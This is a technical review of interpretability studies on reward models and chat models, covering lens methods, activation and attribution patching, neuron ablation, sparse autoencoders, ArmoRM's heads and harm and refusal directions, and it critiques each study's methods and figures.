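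The reward lens adapts the logit lens, which applies a model's final word-predicting step to earlier layers. In ordinary language models, information that later layers rely on may not appear among the logit lens's top predictions (*PatchLens*, 2026). Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens produced no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In two other models, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the last word the model had received.

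Belrose and colleagues then froze the model and trained a linear map for each layer to convert its hidden states into the last layer's format, using the model's own final predictions as the target. The converted states gave much better predictions throughout the network, so the earlier layers contained usable information in a different format. They also found that the statistical structure of hidden states changes gradually with depth and often sharply at the final layer. A similar change in Skywork would produce a late rise in the lens readings.

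The same fix would work for a reward model: fit a separate vector at each layer to predict the model's own final score, then test it on new answers. If the score were predictable at layer 16 but did not appear in the lens there, the late rise would reflect a change of format. If the score were not predictable until layer 29, the model would probably still be computing it in the earlier layers. A probe trained on human labels cannot distinguish these cases, because it may use information that the reward model does not use.

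For building reward models, Nadaf's result mainly means that one cannot cut Skywork off at layer 16 and keep its final head. A new head fitted at that layer could still work well.

### Replacing activations

The lens and the block contributions leave the model unchanged, so they cannot show how the score would change if a block had computed something else. Activation patching tests this directly. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, researchers run the model on one text and save its internal activations. They then run it on a second text while overwriting some activations with the saved ones, and measure how the output changes.

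With a preference pair, one can patch activations in either direction. Inserting the rejected answer's activations into the chosen answer's run tests whether the original activations were necessary for the high score. Inserting the chosen answer's activations into the rejected answer's run tests whether they are sufficient to raise the low score. The two tests can give different results. If a high score requires both block A and block B, inserting the chosen answer's A alone doesn't raise the low score, because B still has the wrong output. If either block is enough, replacing A alone doesn't lower the high score, because B is enough by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore warn against treating the two directions as symmetric.

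In the three-layer example, suppose layer 3's outputs are proportional to the first number of the hidden state, and layers 1 and 2 do not respond to the patch. Replacing layer 1's attention output in the chosen answer's run halves the difference in the first number, from 4 to 2. Layer 3 then adds 4 points to the gap instead of 8, so the gap falls from 10 to 6.

| Block | Contribution | Effect of patching |
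|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | 0 | 4 |
| Layer 1 MLP | 1 | 3 |
| Layer 2 attention | 1 | 3 |
| Layer 2 MLP | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 3 attention | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 3 MLP | 6 | 6 |

Layer 1's attention contributes nothing directly, but patching it has a larger effect than patching three of the blocks that do, because layer 3 uses its output. The patching effects add up to 18, which is more than the whole gap, because some of the same points are counted in the effects of several blocks. The two measures agree exactly for the last MLP because there is no later block for the change to affect.

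### Contribution and causal effect in Skywork and ArmoRM

Nadaf compared the two measures on real reward models by inserting the rejected answer's activations into the chosen answer's run, one block at a time. For each pair, Nadaf ranked the 64 blocks by the size of their contribution and by the size of their patching effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

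| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but the largest patching effects came from the first layer's MLP (30.31), the second layer's MLP (11.53) and the first layer's attention (6.09). For correctness, three attention blocks at relative depths of 0.31 to 0.47 had the largest patching effects, between 13 and 16 points. Nadaf concludes that contributions are useful for exploration but cannot support causal claims.

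The three-layer example shows why the warning is sound. The correlations are much weaker evidence, partly because the sample is so small. Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, the first in its category, so the comparison uses only three pairs per model. Three of the six correlations are statistically significant, and all three are negative. But the test treats the 64 blocks of one pair as the sample, so it doesn't measure how the result would vary across pairs.

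The early effects are also suspiciously large. Replacing the embeddings and every block's output would turn the chosen answer's run into the rejected answer's, and the score would change by the full gap, which averages 6.4 points for helpfulness. Replacing the first MLP's output alone changed the score by 30.31 points, nearly five times the average gap, which suggests that the patch created a state unlike that of either answer. The first layer's blocks process little besides the words themselves, so after the patch the residual stream combines the embeddings of one answer's words with the first layer's processing of the other's. A large effect may then show only that the score depends on the model having a coherent text to process, which would be true of any task. The toolkit includes a check that flags patched states far outside the normal range, but Nadaf did not use it for this comparison.

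The results for the late layers have a different problem. Nadaf reports that patching the late MLPs had almost no effect and attributes this to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating when one block changes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such backup behavior in language models, but in the case they cite, it made up for only about 70% of the lost effect. Nothing can compensate for a change to the last MLP, since no block comes after it. If its 5.60 points are the difference between the two answers, replacing its output at the last token should change the score by about 5.60, apart from the effect of normalization.

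The way the toolkit lines up the two answers could explain the discrepancy. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. When the chosen answer is longer, its last token is never patched, and the score depends only on that token's final hidden state. Patching the last MLP then has no effect, however important the block is. When the rejected answer is longer, the chosen answer's last token receives an activation from the middle of the rejected one. Nadaf considers this way of copying right for pairs that share a prompt, but patching the shared prompt changes nothing, because its activations are the same in both runs.

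Pairs of equal length would avoid both problems. Nadaf's documentation contains one, "2+2 equals 4" and "2+2 equals 5", which differ in a single word. With such pairs, one can replace the last token's whole hidden state with that from the other answer, after each layer in turn. The effect on the score must be zero at the embedding, where both answers have the same last token, and equal to the full gap between the two scores after the last layer. It rises at the layers where the information that decides the score reaches the last token. The result applies only to the kind of difference tested. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching only finds components that process what differs between the two texts.

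Cost is another reason for the small sample. On one A100 GPU, patching all 64 blocks takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for computing their contributions. A faster approximation, attribution patching, estimates each effect from the gradient of the score:

effect of patching a block ≈ (chosen output − rejected output)·(gradient of r with respect to that output)

The gradient includes how later layers respond, which w alone leaves out. In the three-layer example, the gradient is (3, 2) for the blocks of layers 1 and 2, because raising the first number by 1 adds 1 point directly and 2 more through layer 3. Multiplying the output differences by (3, 2) gives 4, 3, 3 and 0, which exactly match the patching effects in the table.

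Real networks are not linear, so the approximation needs checking. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with true patching in two models that control robots. In one, GR00T N1.7, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.97. In the other, the approximation predicted the largest positive effect for a type of change whose true effect was negative. A sensible plan for a reward model is to use gradients on several hundred pairs and check the results with true patching on a few dozen of them.

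Nadaf also added directions for concepts such as agreement, verbosity and confidence to the hidden state and measured the reward. Skywork's reward rose linearly with the amount added, which Nadaf treats as strong evidence that the model represents agreement as a direction. But by default the toolkit adds these directions after the last layer, where adding αv changes the reward by α(w·v), apart from normalization, for any vector v. The reported slopes fit this explanation, since for all six concepts they are between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine similarity between the concept's direction and w. Testing whether the reward model uses a concept would require adding its direction at an earlier layer, where the rest of the network can respond to it.

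### The claim that one middle layer carries alignment

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used patching to argue that preference training acts through a narrow band of middle layers. The study has no reward model. It compares Llama-3.2-1B, which has only learned to predict text, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the chat version of the same network. The measure of preference is how much more probable a model finds the chosen answer than the rejected one:

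margin = log P(chosen answer | prompt) − log P(rejected answer | prompt)

Chaudhury ran both models on 80 preference pairs from Anthropic's data, replaced the base model's hidden states at one layer with the chat model's, and recorded the change in the margin. The effect was largest in the middle of the network, and Chaudhury singles out layer 8 of 16 (the ninth layer, since numbering starts at 0). Replacing the states with random noise, or with the base model's own, changed the margin very little. When Chaudhury mixed the two models' states, the effect grew with the chat model's share.

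The main difficulty is that patching layer 8 can change the output even if alignment is not located in layer 8, because a hidden state contains the result of all the computation before it. Putting the chat model's layer 8 states into the base model therefore imports the effects of whatever training changed in any layer up to that point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this is true of patching in general, since a component copied from another run already reflects that run's earlier layers.

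The same reasoning makes the decline after the middle layers puzzling. If the patch covers every token, as it must to affect the probability of a whole answer, then patching after the last layer gives the base model exactly the chat model's hidden states. Its output would be almost identical to the chat model's, so the effect at the last layer should equal the full difference between the two models. If the effect is instead small there and large in the middle, a mixture of the models favors the chosen answers more strongly than the chat model does, and the peak would be partly a product of the mixing.

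Patching in the other direction gives further reason for doubt, because the margin barely changed when Chaudhury put the base model's states into the chat model. Chaudhury interprets this as information flowing one way, from the chat model to the base model. But if the chat model's preferences had to pass through a bottleneck at layer 8, replacing its states there should have removed them. At best, the results show that the chat model's middle-layer states are sufficient to shift the base model, and suggest that they are not necessary for the chat model's own preferences.

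Chaudhury's second argument for layer 8 comes from LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The inputs are the distances between the two models' hidden states at each layer, and the outcome is the gain in the margin. Only layer 8 received a nonzero coefficient, −0.18. The minus sign means that pairs whose layer 8 states differed more between the models gained less, whereas one would expect them to gain more if the difference at layer 8 were the source of the gain. LASSO also tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the others. Distances at neighboring layers are likely to be highly correlated, because each hidden state includes the one before it, so LASSO could easily select a different layer on another sample of 80 pairs.

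The description of the chat model is also inconsistent. A figure labels the patch "DPO→Base", but the text attributes the chat model to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B*, Meta trained the chat version in several rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning, selection among sampled answers, and DPO. The two models therefore differ in how they handle instructions and conversation as well as in their preferences, and the patch transfers all these differences together.

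Chaudhury also claims that alignment occupies only a few directions. Reducing the chat model's states to their four main components still produced nearly the full effect. The text says these components hold about 15% of the variance, but the table gives a variance ratio of 0.986 and refers to layer 9. The result would be notable if the 15% figure is correct, because the patch would work without most of the variation in the hidden states, whereas at 98.6% the reduction would have removed almost none of it.

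The effect is large for a change in preference. The table gives an average of about 160, presumably in natural logarithms, so each token of a 100-token answer would have become about five times more probable relative to the rejected answer. Chaudhury also found that states recorded on chosen answers raised the margin, while states recorded on rejected answers lowered it. A state recorded on an answer contains information about that answer's words, so inserting it could make those words more probable regardless of what the source model prefers. Inserting the *base* model's states from the chosen answer in the same way would test this.

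### Where training changed the model

Other comparisons of base and chat models show that the layer where patching works can be far from the layers that training changed. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. This is not a preference judgment, but Laubrock swapped both weights and hidden states between versions of the same models from before and after supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how well one 32-layer model, Apertus, judged textbook summaries. A score of 0 is chance, and a negative score means the model tended to label human texts as AI and AI texts as human.

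| Version of Apertus | Score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.43 |
| After fine-tuning | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers from before, other 24 from after | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers from after, other 24 from before | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned, with the earlier version's layer 16 states for the question | 0.41 |
| Not fine-tuned, with the later version's layer 16 states for the question | −0.42 |

Exchanging hidden states halfway through the network transferred the difference from one version to the other. Exchanging the weights of the first eight layers also transferred it, even though the remaining 24 layers came from the other version, so the hidden-state result doesn't show that fine-tuning acted on the middle layers. At layer 16, exchanging hidden states had an effect only at positions after the text, not within the text itself.

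Some of these mixtures scored outside the range of the two original models. The one with eight fine-tuned layers scored −0.50, well below the fine-tuned model's −0.04. A peak in a patching curve can therefore be more extreme than either model's own score, which could also have happened in Chaudhury's experiment. Laubrock found no such overshoot in Apertus on a control task, judging whether statements were true, but points out that the models were far above chance on that task and so harder to disturb.

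Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, found a similar separation in base and chat versions of Llama, including Llama-3.2-3B. Their main example was the instruction to answer in capital letters. Replacing activations identified attention heads in the middle layers, while replacing weights identified mostly neurons in early layers, with little overlap between the two lists. Disabling a few middle-layer heads badly damaged the behavior, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little of it. They infer that the early neurons supply the signal and the middle heads collect it and pass it on.

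Patching effects sometimes peak in late layers rather than middle ones. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found this in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters trained to refuse harmful requests.

To locate what preference training changed, a study would need to swap weights as well as hidden states between the two models, in both directions, and report each effect as a share of the full difference between them. Repeating Chaudhury's experiment this way would take little compute, because a 16-layer model has only 15 points where the two versions can be joined.

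## Whether helpfulness and harmlessness share neurons and directions

A reward model trained on all of HH-RLHF has to learn to judge helpfulness from one half of the data and harmlessness from the other. If both judgments depend on the same parts of the network, training on one could damage the other, and a head meant to measure one could also pick up the other. Nadaf found an overlap between Skywork's top blocks for helpfulness and safety, but blocks are too coarse to settle whether the two judgments use the same parts, so the test has to be done on single neurons.

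### How to test for shared neurons

In this work, a neuron is one of the numbers an MLP computes internally before adding its output to the residual stream. To test whether two objectives share neurons, a researcher fine-tunes three copies of one pretrained model (the backbone), one on helpful pairs, one on harmless pairs and one on both. Because the copies start from the same weights, a given neuron probably has a similar function in each. The researcher ranks each copy's neurons by their activity on its own training data and measures how many of the top-ranked neurons the copies share. Finally, the researcher switches those neurons off, or patches in their activations from another copy, and measures the effect on both objectives.

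Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ran this test on three GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 backbones, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each backbone on three kinds of data with three random seeds, which produced 54 reward models. They trained all the weights on HH-RLHF, then tested the models on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from three reward-model benchmarks.

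### What joint training costs

Tanwar and Atanasova measure how much the joint model keeps of what the single-objective models can do:

retention = items right in the joint model and in at least one single-objective model / items right in at least one single-objective model

The joint model's retention averaged 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks, which the researchers take as evidence that the objectives interfere. But the measure counts the single-objective models' lucky guesses as abilities the joint model should keep. If the joint model's correct answers were unrelated to those of the single-objective models, its retention would equal its accuracy, which was about 50% on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness. The retention figures therefore add little information beyond accuracy.

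Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs is easier to interpret. The table shows this accuracy for the SmolLM2 models, each tested on the kind of data it was trained on.

| Backbone | Helpful only | Harmless only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

Joint training lowers the smallest model's score by about 6 points and the largest model's by only 1. The GPT-2 models show no such trend, though results for the jointly trained version of the largest one varied a lot between seeds. The conflict could be small in the 8-billion-parameter reward models that developers use, but these experiments can't show that.

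Joint training helped a great deal on one benchmark, XSTest. The benchmark contains dangerous requests, for which the refusal should score higher, and harmless requests that only sound dangerous, for which the helpful answer should score higher.

| Reward model | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52% |
| Helpful only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51% |
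| Joint | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75% |

The harmless-only models score refusals higher almost regardless of the request, and the helpful-only models score them lower. Only the joint models have learned to score refusals according to whether they are appropriate. The overall averages don't show this because five of the eight harmlessness tasks contain only requests that should be refused, so a model that always scores refusals higher does well on them.

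The two single-objective models also get nearly opposite results on other tests. On easy pairs from AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction following, the helpful models were right 87% of the time and the harmless ones 18%. On adversarial pairs from LLMBar, where the worse answer looks more helpful, the figures were 23% and 74%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deceptive answers. It seems at least as likely that it teaches the model to mark down anything that looks helpful, which would explain both its high accuracy on LLMBar and its very low accuracy on AlpacaEval.

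### Switching neurons off

For each objective, Tanwar and Atanasova ablated the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that objective's data by setting their activations to zero. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Helpfulness tasks | Harmlessness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | −7.0 | +5.5 |
| Harmless only | +1.1 | −12.9 |
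| Joint | −5.9 | −13.2 |

They conclude that these neurons support their own objective and often suppress the other. The accuracy gains after ablation have a simpler explanation. A damaged model moves toward guessing, which raises its accuracy on any task where it scored below 50%. On XSTest, ablation moved accuracy toward 50% for both kinds of model and both kinds of request. In the harmless-only models, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on dangerous requests and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on harmless ones. In the helpful-only models, it rose from 11.5% to 27.5% on dangerous requests and fell from 91.4% to 70.1% on harmless ones.

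Setting neurons to zero is also a poor test when the neurons were selected for high average activation. A neuron whose activation is 5 on every text would rank near the top, even though it carries no information about which answer is better. Setting it to zero could do a lot of damage, because later layers were trained with its constant output. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing each activation with the neuron's average, which would leave this neuron unchanged.

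Tanwar and Atanasova tried mean ablation and rejected it because the results varied too much. In the largest joint model, however, the conclusion depends on the ablation method. Accuracy on HH-RLHF was 48% after zero ablation and 72% after mean ablation, compared with 73% for the intact model. Mean ablation was erratic in other models, and it reduced the joint SmolLM2-360M's accuracy to 7%, far below chance. In GPT-2 Large, even zero ablation had little effect. The evidence that these particular neurons carry the two objectives is therefore weaker than the average drops in accuracy suggest.

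### The overlap

Tanwar and Atanasova measure overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was about 50% between the helpful and harmless models, 60% between the helpful and joint models, and 50% between the harmless and joint models. By this measure, two lists that each contain 10% of the neurons and overlap by 50% share 6.7% of all neurons. The paper reports that the shared neurons make up under 5% of the network, which would fit if 50% overlap meant half of each list.

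For comparison, they drew random lists with the same proportion of neurons from each layer as the real lists, and these overlapped by 30%. Lists spread evenly over the network would overlap by only about 5%, so the real lists must be concentrated in a few layers, where each includes nearly half of the neurons. The paper's appendix confirms that the listed neurons are concentrated in the last third of the network for all three kinds of reward model. This resembles Skywork, whose score gap also appears late. But raw activations often grow with depth, and if they do here, ranking neurons across the whole network would favor late layers whatever the objective. Ranking neurons within each layer would remove this bias.

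Comparing against random lists also fails to account for neurons that are highly active on almost any conversation. These neurons will rank near the top of both the helpfulness and harmlessness lists even if neither objective depends on them. A better baseline is the overlap between two helpful models trained with different seeds, and such models already exist. If that overlap were 55%, an overlap of 50% between objectives would mean they use nearly the same neurons.

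To see which neurons matter, Tanwar and Atanasova ablated three groups in the joint models:

| Neurons set to zero | Helpfulness tasks | Harmlessness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| Only on the harmless list | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Only on the helpful list | −0.8 | 0.0 |

The shared neurons have by far the largest effect, though they may also be the largest group and are probably the most active. The average effect of removing the harmless-only neurons is small because it combines two opposite changes. Without them, accuracy on XSTest's dangerous requests fell by 5.0 points and accuracy on its harmless requests rose by 6.2, from 62.3% to 68.5%. The joint models were already above 50% on both, so a drift toward guessing can't explain this pattern. The result is the study's clearest evidence of neurons with a specific function, which is to make the model favor refusals.

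In the last experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova patched activations from each single-objective model into the joint one. They scored each task +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. Shared neurons averaged −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, shared neurons averaged close to zero (−0.04), so the opposing effects mostly concern refusals.

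Some neurons push toward refusing at one activation and toward answering at another. Tanwar and Atanasova see this as helpfulness and harmlessness competing for the same neurons, but a model also needs such neurons to choose between refusing and answering. To show harmful competition, one would have to find requests on which the joint model gives such a neuron the wrong activation *because* it was trained on both objectives.

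Chat models provide better-controlled evidence. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) selected neurons in three models of about 7 billion parameters by how much their activation changed during safety training. Patching the activations of about 20,000 of these neurons (3–6% of the total) into a model without that training restored over 90% of the safety gain, while patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The key neurons for safety and helpfulness overlapped strongly, while those for reasoning were distinct. Giving the shared neurons their activations from helpfulness training made the models less safe, and giving them their activations from safety training made the models less helpful. This supports a real trade-off in shared neurons, but the study tested models that write answers, and reward models may not work the same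 way.

### Shared neurons, separate directions

Two objectives can be separable even if they use exactly the same neurons. Suppose a model has two neurons, a and b, and that helpfulness is a + b while harmlessness is a − b. Both objectives use both neurons, but their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, so either value can change while the other stays fixed.

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions. It is a small network trained to rebuild a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

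x ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + constant

Each f is a learned direction, called a feature, and each z is that feature's strength for the current token. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts where it is active.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, applied this to reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters that they had trained on safety data. Their autoencoder took hidden states from three quarters of the way through the model's layers and had 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. They found the features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety, and kept 32. They then reversed the labels of the 5% of training pairs with the largest difference in these features and trained new reward models. The table shows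 the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels reversed (5%) | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Random pairs | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Pairs chosen by the reward model's own scores | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| Pairs chosen by safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Safety judgments deteriorated while chat judgments did not, so the two are at least partly separable. However, the experiment manipulates the training data, so another good way of finding pairs with a clear difference in safety might produce the same result without using features.

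Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, found much cruder features in a preference model trained on HH-RLHF. The model was based on GPT-J and had about 7 billion parameters, and their autoencoders had 32,000 features at each of six layers. They used gradients to shortlist 300 features, then removed each one and measured the change in reward. Web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the reward. Thanks followed by "No problem!" and telling users that they were right and the assistant was wrong both raised it. Adding such phrases to a short answer raised its score even when they were irrelevant to the question.

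Some of these tendencies come directly from the training data. A reader of the study counted 940 training pairs in which only the rejected answer contained a web address and 199 in which only the chosen one did. A penalty on web addresses therefore favors the chosen answer in all but about one in six of these pairs.

Riggs and Brinkmann examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward differences, where crude features are likely to stand out, and removing the features rarely eliminated the whole difference. Their autoencoders also worked worst in the later layers. Flaws are easier to find in an old model trained on noisy data, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) still found biases toward length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. A neuron shared by helpfulness and harmlessness may simply respond to a surface feature that predicts both labels.

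### Whether ArmoRM's safety head measures safety

ArmoRM gives each objective its own direction by design. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze a reward model trained to give a single score and fitted 19 linear heads to its last hidden state. Each head predicts one kind of rating, such as honesty or verbosity. If the labels are accurate, these ratings help explain why an answer scored well.

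An independent audit tested the labels in four ways, first by correlating the heads' scores on 1,600 answers from HH-RLHF. Of the 171 pairs of heads, 25 had correlations above 0.7, including safety with honesty (0.86) and safety with helpfulness (0.71).

Next, the audit trained probes to predict from the last hidden state whether a head's score was above its median, and they were 74–92% accurate. Each score is by definition a linear function of that hidden state, so this accuracy is not evidence that the heads encode something real. A probe with access to the full hidden state should be almost perfect. These probes were presumably less accurate because the audit had first compressed the hidden states to 50 numbers.

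The third analysis compared the heads' weight vectors. They were nearly at right angles, and their angles explained only 28% of the variation in how strongly the scores correlated. Heads at right angles can still give correlated scores. If hidden states have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, heads with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their scores correlate at 0.98. The angles therefore don't establish the audit's inference that the correlations come from the backbone's pretraining. The correlations could also come from the backbone's training to give one overall score, or from the tendency of human and AI raters to give good answers high marks on everything.

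The last analysis tested whether each head scored the preferred answer higher. On 800 HH-RLHF pairs, the safety head did so 52% of the time and the helpfulness head 43%. On RewardBench, the safety head's accuracy was 85% overall and 87–95% on dangerous and offensive requests. According to the audit, the heads work when the test pairs isolate one quality.

The failure on HH-RLHF may have a more specific cause in the choice of test pairs. The audit used the first 800 training pairs, which probably all come from the harmless half because the public dataset loads its harmless files first. A helpfulness head would be expected to do poorly on those pairs, as Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful models did on requests that call for a refusal.

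The audit used HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate human ratings for five qualities, to build pairs that differed clearly in one rating and little in the others. The verbosity head was right on 95% of the verbosity pairs. On the helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness head was right on only 67% and the safety head on 71%. With 200 pairs, that four-point difference could be due to chance. An earlier version of the same dataset also supplied the training ratings for these five heads, so the test is less independent than it looks.

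A more basic problem is that the audit's labels do not match the model. They include harmlessness, engagement, relevance and depth, but Wang and colleagues list no such heads. Only one head was trained on safety labels, and the audit may have given the name "safety" to a different one. The head it calls safety was right on 81% of mathematics pairs. Those pairs involve nothing unsafe, so this result would be odd for a real safety head but normal for one that measures overall quality. It is therefore still unclear whether ArmoRM's safety head measures safety. A repeat with the correct labels should include XSTest's harmless requests, because a head that merely rewards refusals would pass any test containing only dangerous requests.

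### One score or several heads

The XSTest results show what a single linear score needs from the layers below it. Let x be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and let y be 1 for an answer that refuses and −1 for one that complies. The correct score is x·y. If the hidden state contains x and y only as separate directions, a linear head can compute only

r = a·x + b·y

The term a·x cancels when two answers to one request are compared, leaving b·y, which favors refusals on every request or on none. The single-objective models come close to this behavior. A single linear head can do better only if the network combines x and y before the layer where the head is attached. A middle layer could therefore contain both x and y and still be too early for a single head.

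Separate heads offer another way to combine them. ArmoRM's gate computes a weight for each head from the prompt alone, and the final score is the weighted sum:

r = g₁(prompt)·r₁ + … + g₁₉(prompt)·r₁₉

The gate multiplies information about the request by information about the answer, so it can give safety a large weight for dangerous prompts and a small one for mathematics. Wang and colleagues also subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each head, because most heads strongly favored long answers. ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall on RewardBench and 92.2 on safety, compared with 83.6 and 87.8 for the single-score model it was built on. However, the heads and gate were trained on additional data, so a fair comparison would fit a single new head to the same data.

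Separate heads do not guarantee a readable explanation. In the model's online documentation, Wang and colleagues show the weights for a request for synonyms of "beautiful", and the head for code complexity has the largest weight. The gate was trained to predict preferences, and this training did not require it to use the heads according to their names.

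## Locating judgments of harm and the decision to refuse

To score refusals correctly, a reward model needs information about whether the request is harmful and whether the answer refuses it. Researchers have mostly studied where chat models, rather than reward models, represent harm and refusal. They look for a harm direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, and a refusal direction, which separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. The two directions are easy to confuse because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones.

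### The difference in means

The usual way to find such a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects hidden states for two groups of requests at one layer and one token position, averages each group, and subtracts:

direction = mean of group 1 − mean of group 2

The dot product of this direction and a new hidden state is a score, like w·h in a reward head. The method only requires computing two averages, without any training.

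Suppose hidden states have two entries, and a researcher has one request of each kind:

| Request | Hidden state | Score on (3, 1) | Score on (1, 3) | Score on (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (5, 4) | 19 | 17 | 36 |
| Harmful, answered | (4, 1) | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Harmless, refused | (2, 3) | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Harmless, answered | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The vectors for the two harmful requests average (4.5, 2.5) and those for the two harmless ones average (1.5, 1.5), so the harm direction, which is the difference between these averages, is (3, 1). If we group the same four vectors by the model's behavior, the averages are (3.5, 3.5) for refused requests and (2.5, 0.5) for answered ones, so the refusal direction is (1, 3). Each direction correctly separates the requests by its own label.

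The last column shows what happens if the researcher uses only typical cases and subtracts the answered harmless request from the refused harmful one. The result, (4, 4), mixes harm and refusal. It gives the same score to a harmful request that the model answered and a harmless one that it refused, although the first involves only harm and the second only refusal.

### The choice of token

The token position matters as much as the contrast. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared two ways of turning a prompt into one vector in four small chat models. One takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token, after the markers that end the user's turn. The other, max-pooling, takes the largest value of each hidden-state entry across all tokens.

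At the same layer, the harm directions obtained from last-token and max-pooled vectors were about 73° apart (cosine 0.29). Both had an AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, of 0.99. It stayed above 0.90 when each direction scored the other method's vectors. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction and fitted new ones, detection from the last token fell by 0.19–0.40, while detection from max-pooled vectors changed by at most 0.02.

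Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to the extraction method, which may not be the feature the model uses. Some of the 73° angle probably comes from max-pooling itself, because a max-pooled vector combines entries from different tokens and so is not the model's hidden state at any one token. Comparing hidden states at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt would isolate the effect of position.

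The extraction method can also change which layer looks best. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers, the best layer was 20 (relative depth 0.83) with max-pooling and 12 (0.50) with the last token. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the best layer was instead earlier with max-pooling (layer 7, 0.44) than with the last token (layer 11, 0.69). These choices relied on 100 validation prompts and accuracies near the ceiling, so chance may explain some of the differences.

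Harm information can still be present in layers where the curve dips. For max-pooled vectors in the Qwen2.5 models, the difference in means had an AUROC below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20, but a method based on angles stayed above 0.95 in the same layers. The last-token direction reached 0.99 at layer 12 of the chat version.

The data can be misleading too. Researchers often take harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. Llorente-Saguer found that every AdvBench prompt ended in a punctuation mark, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. A classifier using only this final mark separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the mark before fitting any direction.

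### The harm signal through depth

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) followed the harm signal through every layer of four chat models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used linear discriminant analysis to fit a direction at each layer to the last token's hidden state. This method is a version of the difference in means that also accounts for the spread within each group. They then measured the cosine between each prompt's hidden state and that layer's direction.

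In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine for harmful prompts was near zero up to about layer 8 of 32, then rose steadily through the middle layers and reached about 0.4 or more in the last ones. For harmless prompts, it stayed near zero in every layer. The other three models showed the same pattern.

The accuracy of detectors built from different parts of the network doesn't support reading harm from the last layers, even though this looks like evidence for doing so. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The scores for all layers match the paper's averages over eight benchmarks, only one of which supplied training data.

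| Layers used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| 11–21 | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| 22–32 | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Single best layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| All | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
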